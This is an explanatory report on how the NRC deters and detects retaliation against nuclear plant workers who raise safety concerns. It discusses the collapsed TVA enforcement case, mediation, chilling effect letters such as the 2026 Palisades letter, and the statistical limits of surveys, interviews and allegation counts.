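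These fines are small for the owner of a nuclear plant. The NRC team that reviewed retaliation in 1994 thought a fine affected such a company mainly through bad publicity. It still wanted Congress to raise the maximum to $500,000 a day so that the amount would matter more. The current maximum is well below that, even before adjusting for 32 years of inflation.

The NRC can waive the fine, and even the notice of violation, if a company finds and corrects retaliation without government prompting. It can also be lenient if the company settles with the worker early and addresses any wider fear of reporting. It normally won't be lenient if the company punished someone for going to the NRC, or if the manager responsible ranked above a first-line supervisor.

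The NRC rarely fines individuals. It can issue them a notice of violation, which it normally publishes online, or ban them from NRC-licensed work. Bans normally last no more than five years but can be permanent. Serious enforcement of any kind is fairly uncommon. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 such actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, across all types of violations and licensees.

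### The case against the Tennessee Valley Authority

In 2020 the NRC fined TVA and took action against two of its managers for retaliation, but by the end of 2021 it had withdrawn both the fine and the actions against the managers. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021), a ruling by the NRC judges who heard TVA's challenge, describes what happened.

In March 2018 Erin Henderson, TVA's director of corporate nuclear licensing, complained in writing that several colleagues were trying to intimidate and undermine her. They included Beth Wetzel, who worked in her organisation, and Michael McBrearty, who worked on licensing at the Sequoyah plant. Henderson believed McBrearty was targeting her because she had once started an investigation into his relationship with a coworker. But a few of her allegations concerned contact with the NRC. She seemed unhappy that McBrearty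 might have prompted an NRC inspection, and mentioned that Wetzel might have done so too.

John Slater, a TVA lawyer, investigated and concluded in May that McBrearty had harassed Henderson and retaliated against her. TVA put McBrearty on paid leave, and he resigned 83 days later to take another job.

Wetzel had meanwhile gone on loan to the Nuclear Energy Institute in Washington. She emailed Joseph Shea, the vice president who supervised Henderson, that Henderson used company processes to punish people by threatening staff with drug tests, pulling records of when they passed through the gates, and reporting people to the employee concerns program. Slater found some of these criticisms unsubstantiated and others too vague to pursue, and thought Wetzel had repeated them to the point of disrespect. Other TVA lawyers recommended firing her for harassing Henderson. Shea agreed, and an internal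 review board raised no objection. TVA offered Wetzel a no-fault separation agreement. She signed it but withdrew six days later, and TVA fired her on January 14, 2019.

Wetzel's messages could be read as part of a personal feud or as a warning that a manager was frightening people into silence. TVA argued that they had nothing to do with safety. NRC staff thought they belonged to a series of complaints about a chilled work environment.

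The NRC's investigators finished their two inquiries in October 2019 and January 2020, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation* (2020) to Henderson. In August 2020 the NRC (2020) announced a $606,942 fine for TVA, a five-year ban for Shea and the notice to Henderson. It did not ban Henderson because she hadn't made the decisions about leave or firing. Shea's ban took effect immediately, before he could have a hearing.

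Conner & Winters' *Nuclear Employer Alert*, a law firm's newsletter, explains that the NRC doubled the base fine for the employer's treatment of each employee. The fine for Wetzel alone was $600,000, at severity level I, but the agency then reduced the overall total. The newsletter also reports that Shea helped the NRC's case by admitting that he had never counselled Wetzel about her supposedly disrespectful behaviour. An employer that objected to her behaviour might be expected to tell her so before firing her.

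TVA denied all four violations and asked for a hearing (*Tennessee Valley Authority's Answer and Request for Hearing*, 2020). The NRC staff alleged that TVA's legal investigation and review board were "cover" for retaliation, and that TVA's lawyers had set out to confirm conclusions they had already reached.

Shea's case was decided first. Most of the judges on his licensing board found that the staff had no evidence for the "cover" theory and so had not justified banning him before a hearing. The five-member Commission that heads the NRC unanimously upheld the decision on January 15, 2021. A week later the staff withdrew both the ban and Henderson's notice. In February they lowered the severity of the violations against TVA, as NRC's *Reduction of Severity Levels in the October 29, 2020, Order* (2021) records, but they continued to pursue the company on the same theory.

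After lawyers had questioned about 19 people under oath, TVA asked the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board assigned to its case to dismiss it without a hearing. On November 3, 2021, the board dismissed most of it. The NRC staff had treated Henderson's complaint, TVA's investigation and the paid leave as acts of retaliation, arguing that the test was whether an action would deter a reasonable worker from raising concerns. The board said Section 211 and 10 CFR 50.7 also require a tangible change in someone's employment. Neither a colleague's complaint nor an investigation changes anyone's pay or job. The board also cited a long line of federal appeals court decisions that paid leave alone is not an adverse action.

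That left Wetzel's firing, which was plainly an adverse action. The board saw "scant evidence" so far that TVA had fired her for protected activity, but it wanted a hearing on the disputed facts, including whether her complaints concerned safety and whether the review board knew of her alleged contact with the NRC.

The hearing never took place, and no judge ever decided why TVA had fired Wetzel. On November 8, NRC staff withdrew the remaining violation and the whole fine in *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty*. TVA's lawyers at Pillsbury announced the result in *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA*.

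### Why the NRC often settles

The NRC can avoid this kind of defeat through mediation. At the enforcement stage, the NRC, not the worker, negotiates with the company. They can mediate before the enforcement conference, after a notice of violation, or after the NRC imposes a fine but before the company asks for a hearing. Either side can withdraw. The NRC may also offer mediation to an individual manager.

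The mediation talks are confidential, but the NRC normally puts the terms in a confirmatory order, publishes it and issues a press release. According to the policy text Wright approved, these orders typically require broader corrections than ordinary enforcement would. When the NRC revised its staff manual in July 2026, it made clear that getting these broader corrections is one reason it agrees to mediate (*Enforcement Manual Change Notice*, 2026).

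The technician's case shows why mediation is attractive. A $296,000 fine would punish her employer for one demotion. In mediation, the company might agree to retrain managers at all its plants and have an outsider check whether workers there feel free to raise concerns. The NRC could then enforce those promises through a binding order. Such promises don't always produce lasting change. TVA's Watts Bar plant, for example, came under one order in 2009 and another in 2017.

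Critics can fairly object that mediation hides guilt. The company avoids a formal finding that it retaliated, and the best evidence of what its managers did may be in the confidential talks. A coworker who reads the order will learn about the new training but may not learn whether the manager who demoted the technician broke the law. The training may not reassure anyone if he is still the technician's boss.

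The NRC replies that the public can see the order, and that the reforms protect far more people than a finding about one case would. The agency can also refuse to mediate in particularly egregious cases, though its enforcement director must approve the refusal. The TVA case shows the risk of not settling, since the NRC spent more than a year defending its penalties and ended with no finding, no fine and no reforms. That risk is a good reason to settle when the evidence is uncertain, but a weaker one when the NRC has clear proof that a manager retaliated, because coworkers then have the most to gain from a public finding.

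### Checking discipline before it happens

A company can try to catch retaliation before it punishes an employee. TVA tries to do this with an Executive Review Board, which checks that a proposed action fits company practice and isn't retaliation. The board typically includes a senior vice president, the head of the panel that monitors nuclear safety culture, and people from human resources, the legal department and the employee concerns program. When it reviewed the proposal to fire Wetzel, the board considered whether protected activity had contributed "in any way" and concluded that it had not.

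A board like this can stop a manager who acts in anger, and having to explain himself to it may deter him from trying. But the board relies on what people tell it. It based its decision on Wetzel on Shea's own evaluation, and the legal department, which normally has a seat on the board, had recommended firing her. If the technician's manager tells a review board that she is slow and difficult, the members need to see how he treated other slow and difficult people. It would also help to hear from her.

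The NRC does not require companies to have review boards, but its 1996 policy expects senior managers to make sure someone at the right level investigates a retaliation complaint and, if necessary, reconsiders the action the employee complained about. A draft had suggested that senior managers get personally involved, but the NRC softened this after commenters objected that it was too prescriptive.

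The policy also suggests a "holding period", in which the company maintains or restores a worker's pay and benefits while it reconsiders the action or the Labor Department investigates. During that time, the technician would get her old pay back, and the company would not have to admit that it had retaliated. She could afford to wait for an answer, and her coworkers would see that raising a concern had not immediately cost her money.

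The 1994 NRC team wanted power plants to adopt holding periods voluntarily. It proposed that using a holding period count as a reason for a lighter penalty if the NRC later found retaliation. Some commenters objected that employers should decide for themselves whether to use one, and that the NRC should not consider that choice when judging whether a company had acted reasonably. The final policy says only that managers "may find it desirable". The company's main risk is paying an employee for months when its action against her was justified, but one salary is a modest cost for a nuclear plant.

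The TVA ruling makes it safer for companies to keep paying people during a dispute. If paid leave counted as retaliation, a company could break the law by sending a worker home on full pay while it investigated. Still, coworkers may well conclude that someone who is absent for 83 days is being punished. Courts have also warned that paid leave could become unlawful if the employer is exceptionally slow to investigate. It seems better to keep the worker in her job where possible.

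Training is another way to prevent retaliation. The NRC's 2005 guidance suggests teaching managers what counts as protected activity and adverse action, so that they recognise a potentially retaliatory decision before they make it. In 2004, the agency had turned down a petition for a rule on such training.

### Should managers be punished personally?

The main argument for punishing managers is deterrence. The company pays the fine, while the manager who retaliated may lose nothing. A five-year ban could end his career in the industry, so he has a strong reason to ask for advice before disciplining someone who has raised concerns. For this reason, the 1994 team recommended that the NRC consider using the deliberate misconduct rule in retaliation cases.

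The argument against punishing managers individually is that they may become afraid to discipline poor performers. Plants encourage everyone to report problems, so almost anyone a manager wants to discipline may have raised a safety concern at some point. A manager who worries that giving a warning could lead to a federal investigation of him personally may leave a careless worker in place, which is also bad for safety.

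Henderson's experience gives this worry some support. The NRC published a notice that accused her by name of deliberate misconduct, partly because she had complained that McBrearty was retaliating against her. The NRC's own judges, on the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, later said that this complaint could not be a violation. They thought TVA had to look into her allegation, and asked how an employer could know, before investigating a complaint, whether protected activity had prompted it. Other managers who heard about the case might have hesitated to report harassment by someone who talked to the NRC.

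Under its enforcement policy, the NRC normally acts against people without NRC operating licences only if their misconduct was deliberate, and it considers their position and responsibility. To avoid discouraging witnesses, it typically doesn't punish workers who report misconduct they deliberately took part in, if they ranked below supervisor and met other conditions.

These safeguards work only if the NRC has good evidence of what a manager intended. An email telling a supervisor to get rid of the technician because of her valve report would justify a ban, and few competent managers would feel threatened by a ban based on such evidence. Shea's case rested on an inference that lawyers and a review board had helped him hide his motive, and he was banned before he could contest it. The NRC could reduce the risk to managers who act in good faith by holding a hearing before a ban takes effect,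 unless the person poses an immediate danger. But a manager who did retaliate would then stay in charge of the same workers for longer.

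## What does the NRC expect, and what can it do when workers are afraid?

The NRC can fine a company for retaliation only if it can show that retaliation took place, but workers can be afraid even when nobody has retaliated. If the technician's manager demotes her for a good reason but never explains it, the rest of her crew may stop reporting faults. The NRC deals with this kind of fear mostly through stated expectations, inspections and public letters.

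### The 1993 review

Whistleblowers complained in the early 1990s that the government did too little to protect them, and in June 1993 the NRC's inspector general agreed. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reported that workers also objected that the Labor Department took too long to handle their cases and that the NRC did not get involved in the meantime. In July 1993 the NRC's most senior staff official set up the review team that also surveyed companies' concerns programs.

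The team wrote to about 300 people, including workers who had filed retaliation complaints and their lawyers. It also held public meetings near plants that had produced complaints. From 1990 to 1992, the NRC received 433 allegations of retaliation connected with power reactors. It normally left such cases to the Labor Department, and its own investigators completed only about 16 full investigations involving retaliation a year. Labor Department investigators were supposed to finish within 30 days but averaged about 80. After a judge's decision, the Secretary of Labor took about 15 more months to rule. The team heard of workers who had mortgaged their homes to keep a case going.

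The team concluded that the word "protection" misled people. In law it meant that retaliation was illegal. Many workers wrongly thought it also meant that a federal agency would defend them, investigate every complaint or back them in court. The team saw that a more accurate notice about the process might discourage workers from using it.

The review produced 47 recommendations, according to a later NRC paper. The team wanted a full-time senior official to oversee allegations, about 18 more full investigations of retaliation a year, and a survey to test whether workers felt free to speak. It also wanted the NRC to contact a company's senior managers before any retaliation happened, if a worker had a credible fear of it and agreed to be named. *Response to the Report of the Review Team* (Taylor, 1994) gave the Commission a plan for carrying out the recommendations, and the NRC created the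 senior post.

The team also recommended a policy statement rather than a regulation on the work environment, because it thought a mandate could not create the right attitude in a company.

### What the 1996 policy asks for

The Commission issued the policy statement in May 1996. The NRC wants companies to make people comfortable raising problems with their own supervisors, and to keep other routes open for those who aren't. It suggests that companies reward ideas that improve safety as well as those that save money. It also suggests training supervisors, partly so that a cost-cutting drive doesn't make them seem unwilling to hear about expensive problems.

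When a company disciplines someone who has raised concerns, the Commission suggests telling coworkers, as far as privacy allows, why the action wasn't retaliation. In the technician's case, an honest explanation might stop a rumour before her whole crew stopped raising concerns.

Contractors should maintain the same kind of environment for their own staff, and the licensee should check that they do. The licensee can write this into the contract, ask for reports of alleged retaliation, and tell the contractor to correct any problems.

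Under the policy, the NRC expects that workers who come to it with concerns will normally tell their employer too. This caused a dispute with the Labor Department. In June 1994, in a case against Florida Power & Light, the Secretary of Labor ruled that a company may not fire a worker for refusing to tell managers about safety concerns he had chosen to take to the NRC. The NRC's chairman, Selin, wrote to the Secretary to stress that workers also have a duty to inform managers. The Secretary replied that the right and the duty were independent and did not conflict.

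According to Taylor (1996), in *Policy Statement, "Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry"*, the Labor Department then asked the NRC to encourage workers to come forward without having to tell the company. The Commission kept its expectation that workers would tell the company, but warned companies that it would look closely at any case of punishing someone for going to the NRC first. This satisfied the Labor Department.

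The policy is not binding; the Commission wrote that its expectations and suggestions "do not establish new requirements". Industry commenters had objected to the draft's emphasis on concerns programs, and some people questioned whether the programs helped build a strong safety culture. In response, the NRC said more plainly that companies could choose whether to have a program. It said they should consider how many people they employ, how complex and hazardous the work is, and how often their workers have gone to the NRC.

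The National Nuclear Safety Network, a coalition of current and former industry whistleblowers, objected for a different reason. It thought the NRC needed strict enforcement rather than a policy, and suggested automatic sanctions like those for workers who are unfit for duty. Taylor replied that a retaliation case is much harder to decide than a drug test, because the evidence is almost always circumstantial. The collapse of the NRC's case against TVA in 2021 is some evidence for his view.

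### The 1997 proposal for a rule

Within a year, the NRC was asking whether the policy was enough. An independent review of the Millstone plant in Connecticut and industry-wide allegation data suggested that some companies were not meeting it. In February 1997 the NRC published draft language for a possible regulation that would have required licensees to "establish and maintain a safety-conscious work environment".

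The draft listed signs of trouble that the NRC would weigh together:

- Labor Department or NRC investigators find that the company retaliated against someone.
- More workers complain to the NRC about harassment.
- More workers take technical concerns to the NRC, especially if fewer use the company's own program.
- The concerns program is slow to answer, leaks names or fails to get problems fixed.
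- The company cuts costs at the expense of safety.

If the NRC decided that a company had failed, it could order the company to set up a concerns program, pay for an independent survey, or create an independent group to oversee the work environment. It could also require a holding period, during which the company would keep paying a worker who alleged retaliation. The NRC also considered a broader version that would have required every licensee, whatever its record, to run regular surveys and offer holding periods.

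The NRC saw several advantages in a rule. It would make clear that a company's treatment of people who raise concerns is part of its fitness to run a plant. Companies might be less likely to challenge orders based on published criteria than orders the NRC devised case by case. The narrower version would change little for good performers, since its specific measures applied only to companies that had failed.

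Almost all 31 commenters thought existing requirements were sufficient. The trade association NEI called the proposal an "unjustified radical departure from existing policy". It argued that the NRC's assessments would be subjective, and that a mistaken assessment could damage morale and persuade workers that managers treated concerns unfairly. It also thought the NRC had no power to impose holding periods, and that these periods would encourage baseless complaints.

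The Union of Concerned Scientists, usually a critic of the industry, also opposed the proposal. It thought the 1996 policy would be enough if the NRC enforced its existing rules rigorously and consistently. A local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers supported the proposal because it considered the current regulations inadequate.

Callan's *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments* (1997) recommended dropping the proposal. The Commission agreed in January 1998, according to Hoyle's *Staff Requirements Memorandum* (1998), and published its reasons the next month in the NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* (1998). It wanted the flexibility to respond to each case differently. It still planned to watch for warning signs, because a company that has lost its workers' trust may find it very hard to regain that trust.

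### Guidance instead of a rule

In March 2003 the Commission told its staff to write guidance on the best ways to encourage people to speak up. The staff published an outline in February 2004 and received 17 sets of comments, which they answered in the NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2004). Most commenters, including industry and whistleblower representatives, broadly agreed with the content. One concern was that the term "best practices" implied that someone had objectively shown the practices to work, which nobody had. The staff removed the term from the title, mainly because workplaces differ.

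The industry mainly objected to the NRC issuing guidance at all. When the staff published the full draft that October, they asked people to comment only on its content, since the Commission had already approved issuing it. NEI repeated its objection anyway. In a letter, NEI vice president Dugger (2004) wrote that inspectors might treat the guidance as a de facto standard. He wanted the NRC to promise in the text that it would never use a company's failure to follow the guidance as evidence of a deficient program.

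NEI also thought the draft's details intruded on management. For example, the draft suggested that senior managers review any proposed discipline more serious than an oral reprimand, to make sure it wasn't retaliation. Dugger argued that this would cover many cases unrelated to safety concerns and distract the people responsible for running the plant safely.

The NRC issued the final guidance in August 2005. It cited the guidance and the 1996 policy to describe what it expects when it wrote to the Palisades plant about frightened workers in 2026. NEI was therefore partly right that the guidance would become a standard, although a company that ignores it has not broken a rule.

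In 2011 the Commission issued a broader policy statement on safety culture, which lists an environment for raising concerns as one trait of a good safety culture. It too sets expectations and is not a regulation.

### Should the NRC have a binding rule?

The best argument for a rule requiring a safety-conscious work environment is that, without one, the NRC may have to wait for harm before it can act. Callan acknowledged that such an environment is "not an enforceable requirement". When the environment fails, the NRC can take enforcement action against the results, such as retaliation or a failure to correct problems as Criterion XVI requires.

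If the technician's coworkers mistake a lawful demotion for retaliation and stop reporting sticking valves, her manager hasn't broken any rule. The plant may be violating Criterion XVI by leaving the valves unrepaired, but the NRC might not find out until a valve fails in an emergency. A rule on the work environment would let the NRC order changes as soon as it had good evidence that the crew was afraid.

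One argument against a rule is that fear is hard to measure. The 1993 review team pointed out that a poorly run plant might have few allegations because its workers don't notice problems, or because they notice many but are too scared to report them. A company could reasonably object to a fine that depended on which explanation an inspector believed.

A rule might also lead companies to do the minimum. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, said in 2002 that regulatory demands on safety culture could defeat their own purpose by "stifling self-generated initiatives". Dugger applied the same argument to the work environment. A company that has to run an annual survey, for example, may put its effort into getting a good score.

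These objections apply more strongly to a general duty to have a good work environment than to specific requirements, because an inspector can easily check whether a plant has a concerns program or has commissioned an independent survey. But a rule that only required programs would probably change little, since most plants already had them in 1993 and their success depends on workers' trust.

A narrower rule could require an independent survey and a correction plan after the NRC finds that a group of workers is afraid. The NRC already makes such findings, so the rule would not add any subjective judgement. It might also give the NRC little new power, since the Commission said in 1998 that it could already issue orders to deal with these problems. But it would make the company's obligations clear from the start, whereas the NRC now usually begins by asking the company to act.

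### Chilling effect letters

The NRC usually asks by sending a chilling effect letter, a practice it began in 1988. It sent the letters after Labor Department investigators had found retaliation but before the department reached a final decision, which could take years. Even if the company denied retaliating, it had to explain why it had acted against the worker, what its own investigation had found, and what it was doing to keep other workers from being discouraged from raising concerns. Some companies first learned from one of these letters that a contractor's employee had filed a complaint.

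The 1993 review team wanted the NRC to send fewer of these letters. It thought a letter was usually unnecessary if the company kept the worker on full pay during the dispute. It recommended letters mainly for companies that contested a finding of retaliation without offering such a holding period, and it wanted the NRC to follow up on the replies.

The NRC now also sends letters when it has made no finding about any individual worker. It sent one to Palisades after an inspection found fear among workers in two departments. The instructions for NRC staff are in the agency's *Allegation Manual* (2016), not in a regulation.

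A chilling effect letter imposes no penalty, so much of its force comes from publicity. The NRC publishes the letter and the company's reply, and in the Palisades case it also issued a news release (NRC, 2026). If a fine hurts a power company mainly through bad publicity, as the 1993 team thought, a letter can have much of the same effect without the NRC having to prove a violation. The company also knows the NRC could follow the letter with more inspections, a formal demand for information or an order.

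Through publicity, workers who were afraid to speak also learn that the regulator has taken the problem seriously and that their managers know they are being watched. But a letter that names a department can put its staff in a difficult position, because their managers may wonder who talked to the inspectors. The company also has less opportunity to defend itself, because a letter with no violation carries no penalty that it could contest before a licensing board, as TVA could with its fine.

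### Palisades in 2026

Holtec International is trying to make Palisades, in Michigan, the first US reactor to restart after closing for decommissioning. Routine inspections and other sources suggested that some workers there might be afraid to raise concerns. On July 20, 2026, the NRC began a special inspection, described in NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026). Three inspectors, including the agency's safety culture program manager, read records, observed work and interviewed staff. They finished on September 3, after Holtec had started loading fuel into the reactor.

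The inspectors found no violations, and most staff felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. But the NRC concluded that two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, had a chilled work environment. It saw signs that people there hesitated to use "all available avenues" because they feared retaliation. Such a person might mention a problem to a colleague but not put it in writing or take it to the NRC.

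Both departments can catch problems that other people miss. A supply chain employee might notice that a replacement valve has arrived with doubtful paperwork. Quality assurance staff check other people's work, and the 1996 policy mentions their group as a place where workers can take concerns they don't want to raise with a supervisor. If quality assurance staff are afraid, workers elsewhere in the plant may lose that option.

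The NRC was nonetheless confident that the problem would not affect the restart. It pointed to other safeguards, including independent checks, supervision and cooperation between departments. A plant shouldn't depend on one department to catch every fault, but independent checking is partly quality assurance's own job, and supervision doesn't help much if workers fear their supervisor. The NRC did not say in its letter whom the workers feared.

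Palisades' managers had a chance to find the problem earlier. The inspectors found relevant information in the plant's corrective action program, its employee concerns program and other sources. The plant's reporting systems had therefore recorded at least some signs of fear. The bigger failure was that whatever managers did about the problem before the inspection did not work.

The NRC sent Holtec a chilling effect letter on October 13. It asked the company to tell the workforce about the letter and to have an independent organisation evaluate the work environment, with enough interviews or surveys to support firm conclusions. Before the evaluation started, Holtec was to send a plan that covered five items:

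1. Any immediate steps to provide reassurance that performance is acceptable during the evaluation.
2. How the evaluators are independent of the affected departments.
3. How Holtec will deal with the possibility that other departments have the same problem.
4. What corrective actions it will take, and how it will measure whether they work.
5. How it will address the effectiveness of its corrective action program and employee concerns program.

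The third item takes the "extent of condition" check that plants use for faulty equipment and applies it to the workforce. The fifth is probably the most important in the long term, because a new survey will achieve little if managers don't act on its findings.

The plan was due within 30 days, by November 12, and the NRC wanted to meet Holtec about two weeks after receiving it. It is unclear whether Holtec met the deadline.

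The restart has continued. Three days after the letter, Combs (2026) reported in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* that the NRC would let Holtec retrieve a fuel assembly that had tipped over and stopped fuel loading in September. By November 30 Holtec had finished loading fuel and reassembled the reactor head, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

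The letter alone is therefore unlikely to delay Holtec's restart, but the company could face more bad publicity and closer inspection if the two departments don't improve. The letter sets no test for when they have improved, so much may depend on the measures Holtec proposes and whether the NRC accepts them.

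## How can anyone tell whether workers feel free to speak?

Most staff at Palisades felt free to raise concerns, but it took a special inspection to establish that staff in two departments did not. Companies and the NRC usually rely on surveys, interviews, counts of complaints, and the records of concerns programs, all of which are less intensive than a special inspection. People who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to admit it, so any of these methods can miss them.

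### Surveys

A survey is the only practical way to ask everyone at a plant the same question. Repeated surveys can show whether confidence is rising or falling, and a breakdown by department can show where it is low. But a good average can hide a small group with serious problems.

Suppose all 600 workers at the technician's plant answer a question about whether they can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. She works in a valve maintenance department of twelve.

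| Group | Workers | Feel free to speak | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve maintenance | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Everyone else | 588 | 538 | 91% |
| Whole site | 600 | 540 | 90% |

If managers won the trust of all twelve people in valve maintenance, the site's score would rise only from 90% to 92%. A plant manager who sees only the total cannot tell that the department has a problem.

The obvious remedy is to report each department separately, but this makes it harder to keep answers anonymous. Suppose the survey company withholds results for any group with fewer than ten replies, and five of a department's twelve workers don't reply because they don't trust the promise of anonymity. The company then merges the other seven replies into the results for the whole maintenance division, where they make little difference. A department's response rate is therefore worth checking even when its answers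 are unavailable.

Surveying a random sample makes this worse. To test willingness to report in 2006, TVA's inspector general selected 335 people, about one in 22 of those with access to the company's nuclear plants. At that rate, there is a 57% chance that nobody from a department of twelve is selected.

Managers can also improve a survey score without changing how they treat anyone. They can run the survey just after paying bonuses, or let staff know that a bad result will bring more inspections and meetings. They can also ask an easy question, such as whether employees would report a serious safety problem. Almost anyone would say yes, including people who would report a fire but not their supervisor's mistake.

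The NRC does little to check whether workers feel free to speak. Under its September 2026 inspection procedure, inspectors who review a company's safety culture survey focus on how the company responded to the results rather than on the quality of the survey.

### Interviews and focus groups

Interviews can reveal what happened, whom people are afraid of, and whether they are keeping quiet out of fear or because they already have too much work. Under the NRC's procedure, inspectors should talk mostly to people who aren't supervisors, from a range of departments, including both newer and mid-career staff. They should also interview contractors who have worked at the site for at least six months. That minimum leaves out people who come for a few weeks to help with a refuelling shutdown, some of whom may be especially worried about getting their next job.

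Inspectors can raise the subject during other conversations, arrange separate interviews, or hold focus groups of eight to ten or more people. Everyone in a focus group should be at the same supervisory level, so that nobody has to speak in front of their boss. Only an inspector trained to run focus groups may lead one, and the NRC strongly prefers someone qualified to assess safety culture.

The procedure suggests questions, which inspectors can put in their own words. They include:

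- Do you feel free to raise concerns with managers, and with the NRC, without fear of retaliation?
- Do you know of any employee or contractor who hesitated to raise a concern?
- If you don't like the answer you get, can you take the concern to a higher level?
- Has anything happened in the past two years that affects your willingness to raise safety issues?
- Are you confident that the employee concerns program will keep your name confidential?
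- How do managers react when a safety concern delays the schedule?

The first question is the easiest to answer dishonestly, because workers know what the company's policy says. The second is better because the technician can describe her crew's fear without admitting her own. The last is also useful because it prompts people to describe a real event, and a rehearsed answer will often sound vague.

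In a focus group, one person's story may encourage others to tell theirs, but people may stay quiet if they suspect that someone in the room will repeat what they say. A company that wants a good result could remind everyone of the policy the week before, or send only its most satisfied employees to speak with inspectors. Inspectors can counter the second tactic by choosing the participants themselves.

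A bigger difficulty is that inspectors can interview only a few people. The NRC allows about 12 hours per topic for its yearly follow-ups, which is enough for 16 interviews of 45 minutes each, with no time left to write anything up. If inspectors picked 16 of the 600 workers at random, they would have a 72% chance of meeting nobody from valve maintenance. One of the procedure's warning signs is that several people in the same work group are unwilling to raise concerns. To find that in valve maintenance, inspectors would need to meet at least two of its twelve workers, and they would have about a 4% chance of doing so.

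Inspectors would do far better if they knew which department to examine, since a single focus group could include most of its workers. For this reason, they are supposed to review other evidence first, including survey results, allegations, concerns program records and anything the resident inspectors have noticed.

### Counting allegations

The number of allegations workers make to the NRC is attractive as evidence because the company doesn't control it. A sudden rise may mean workers have stopped trusting their managers, but it also shows they are still willing to talk to the regulator.

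The procedure gives two examples of a worrying number: a jump that takes a plant to at least double the industry average for that year, and a total of more than three times the average for at least two years in a row. The NRC offers these as illustrations, not fixed limits, and the procedure doesn't give the average.

These thresholds are hard to use if the average is small. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average is three allegations per plant per year and that allegations arrive independently of one another. The first threshold is then six.

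| Plant | Allegations in an average year | Chance of six or more in a given year | Chance of none or one in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 3 | 8% | 20% |
| Workers go to the NRC twice as often | 6 | 55% | 2% |
| Fear stops half of the allegations | 1.5 | Under 1% | 56% |

Even if all 55 plants were equally healthy, four or five would reach six allegations each year by luck. Real allegations also come in clusters, because one dispute can prompt several people to call, which would produce more false alarms. The plant where workers really go to the NRC twice as often would be missed in almost half of all years.

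The higher threshold in this example is ten or more allegations in each of two consecutive years. A typical plant would almost never cross it by chance. But a plant with four times the average allegation rate would have only a 57% chance of crossing it in any given pair of years, and by the time it did, its workers would have been unhappy for two years.

Neither threshold would flag the plant in the last row, where people are too frightened to call the NRC. Adding a lower limit to flag plants with very few allegations wouldn't help much. If one plant in ten were like this and the rest were typical, workers would be frightened at only about a quarter of the plants with zero or one allegation. A company can lower its count by dealing with problems before anyone feels the need to call, or by making it risky to be seen with an inspector, and the figures would look the same either way.

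The share of internal reports that are anonymous can be more revealing. If one department files a tenth of its reports anonymously and the rest of the plant files almost none, that department's staff probably have a reason. The reason may not be fear, since some people just want to avoid follow-up questions. A company can also reduce the share to zero by making everyone log in to file a report.

Several of the procedure's other warning signs are based on problems the NRC already knows about, such as an open chilling effect letter, a recent penalty for serious retaliation, or a confirmatory order that involved retaliation. These are good reasons to keep watching a plant, but they won't help the NRC find a new problem.

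### Concerns program records and monitoring panels

The files of an employee concerns program show which departments people come from, what they complain about and whether they fear their supervisor. NRC inspectors can use the files, but may discuss the contents only with people who have a right to see them. The files can't show how many people stayed away, so a very low number of cases may mean that the plant has very few problems or that nobody trusts the program. Staff can also make the figures look better by recording a complaint about a supervisor's temper as a personnel matter, or by settling it in conversation without opening a file.

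Plants also have panels that monitor safety culture. Their main advantage is that they can combine weak evidence. For example, a panel might notice that five of the twelve workers in valve maintenance didn't answer the survey, two have asked for transfers, one has sent an anonymous complaint, and the department now files half as many condition reports as it did last year. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, but together they are a good reason to send someone to talk to the department.

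A panel's members work for the company, and if the maintenance manager is one of them, the discussion could easily turn to who has been complaining. Even an honest panel will miss a problem in one department if it receives only site-wide totals. The NRC considers it a good sign if a plant uses a monitoring program, a concerns program and a board that checks whether disciplinary action might make other workers afraid to speak up. An inspector can confirm fairly quickly that all three exist, but it takes longer to find out whether they detect problems.

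No record shows which workers are afraid to speak, so the best way to check one kind of evidence is to compare it with another. NRC inspectors are supposed to compare their own interviews with the company's survey. If the two disagree, the less favourable result deserves more attention because workers usually have more reason to hide fear than to invent it, although someone with a grievance may exaggerate.

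### What the NRC changed in 2026

The NRC used to have to make this comparison at every plant during its team inspection every two years. In May 2026, the review of workers' willingness to raise concerns became optional.

| | From January 2024 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of willingness to speak | Required in every team inspection | One of several optional topics for yearly follow-ups |
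| Maximum time between reviews | About two years | None |
| Specialists suggested for the team | Include safety culture assessors | Don't include them |
| Documents suggested for the team to request | Include safety culture assessments and concerns program procedures | Include neither |
| Sign of a good environment | Workers seem willing to use at least one means of raising concerns | Workers seem willing to use "available avenues" |

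The new wording in the last row is arguably stricter, because a plant could previously pass if its workers would report concerns to a hotline but not to a supervisor. The stricter standard will do little good at a plant where no inspector asks workers about this, although confirming that plants have a safety-conscious work environment is still one of the procedure's official objectives.

The NRC had argued about this inspection for more than 20 years. According to *Commissioner David A. Wright's Comments on SECY-22-0087*, one of the written votes that commissioners publish, the inspection began in 1999 as an annual visit. Several senior inspectors objected that it took two or three years to see whether a plant's corrective actions had worked, and the NRC moved to a two-year cycle. The agency's staff proposed a three-year cycle in 2019, withdrew the proposal in 2021, and recommended keeping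 the two-year cycle in 2022.

In between, a staff team had reviewed the whole inspection and found no data that settled the question. Commissioners disagreed about what the team had concluded. Wright understood the team to mean that less frequent inspections would not raise the risk of missing a significant issue, but the passage Caputo quotes in *Commissioner Caputo’s comments on SECY-22-0087* states that they would raise that risk.

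Both nonetheless voted for three years. Caputo argued that resident inspectors already looked at corrective actions daily, twice a year and annually, so the team was largely reviewing earlier reviews. Wright cited a saving equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff a year.

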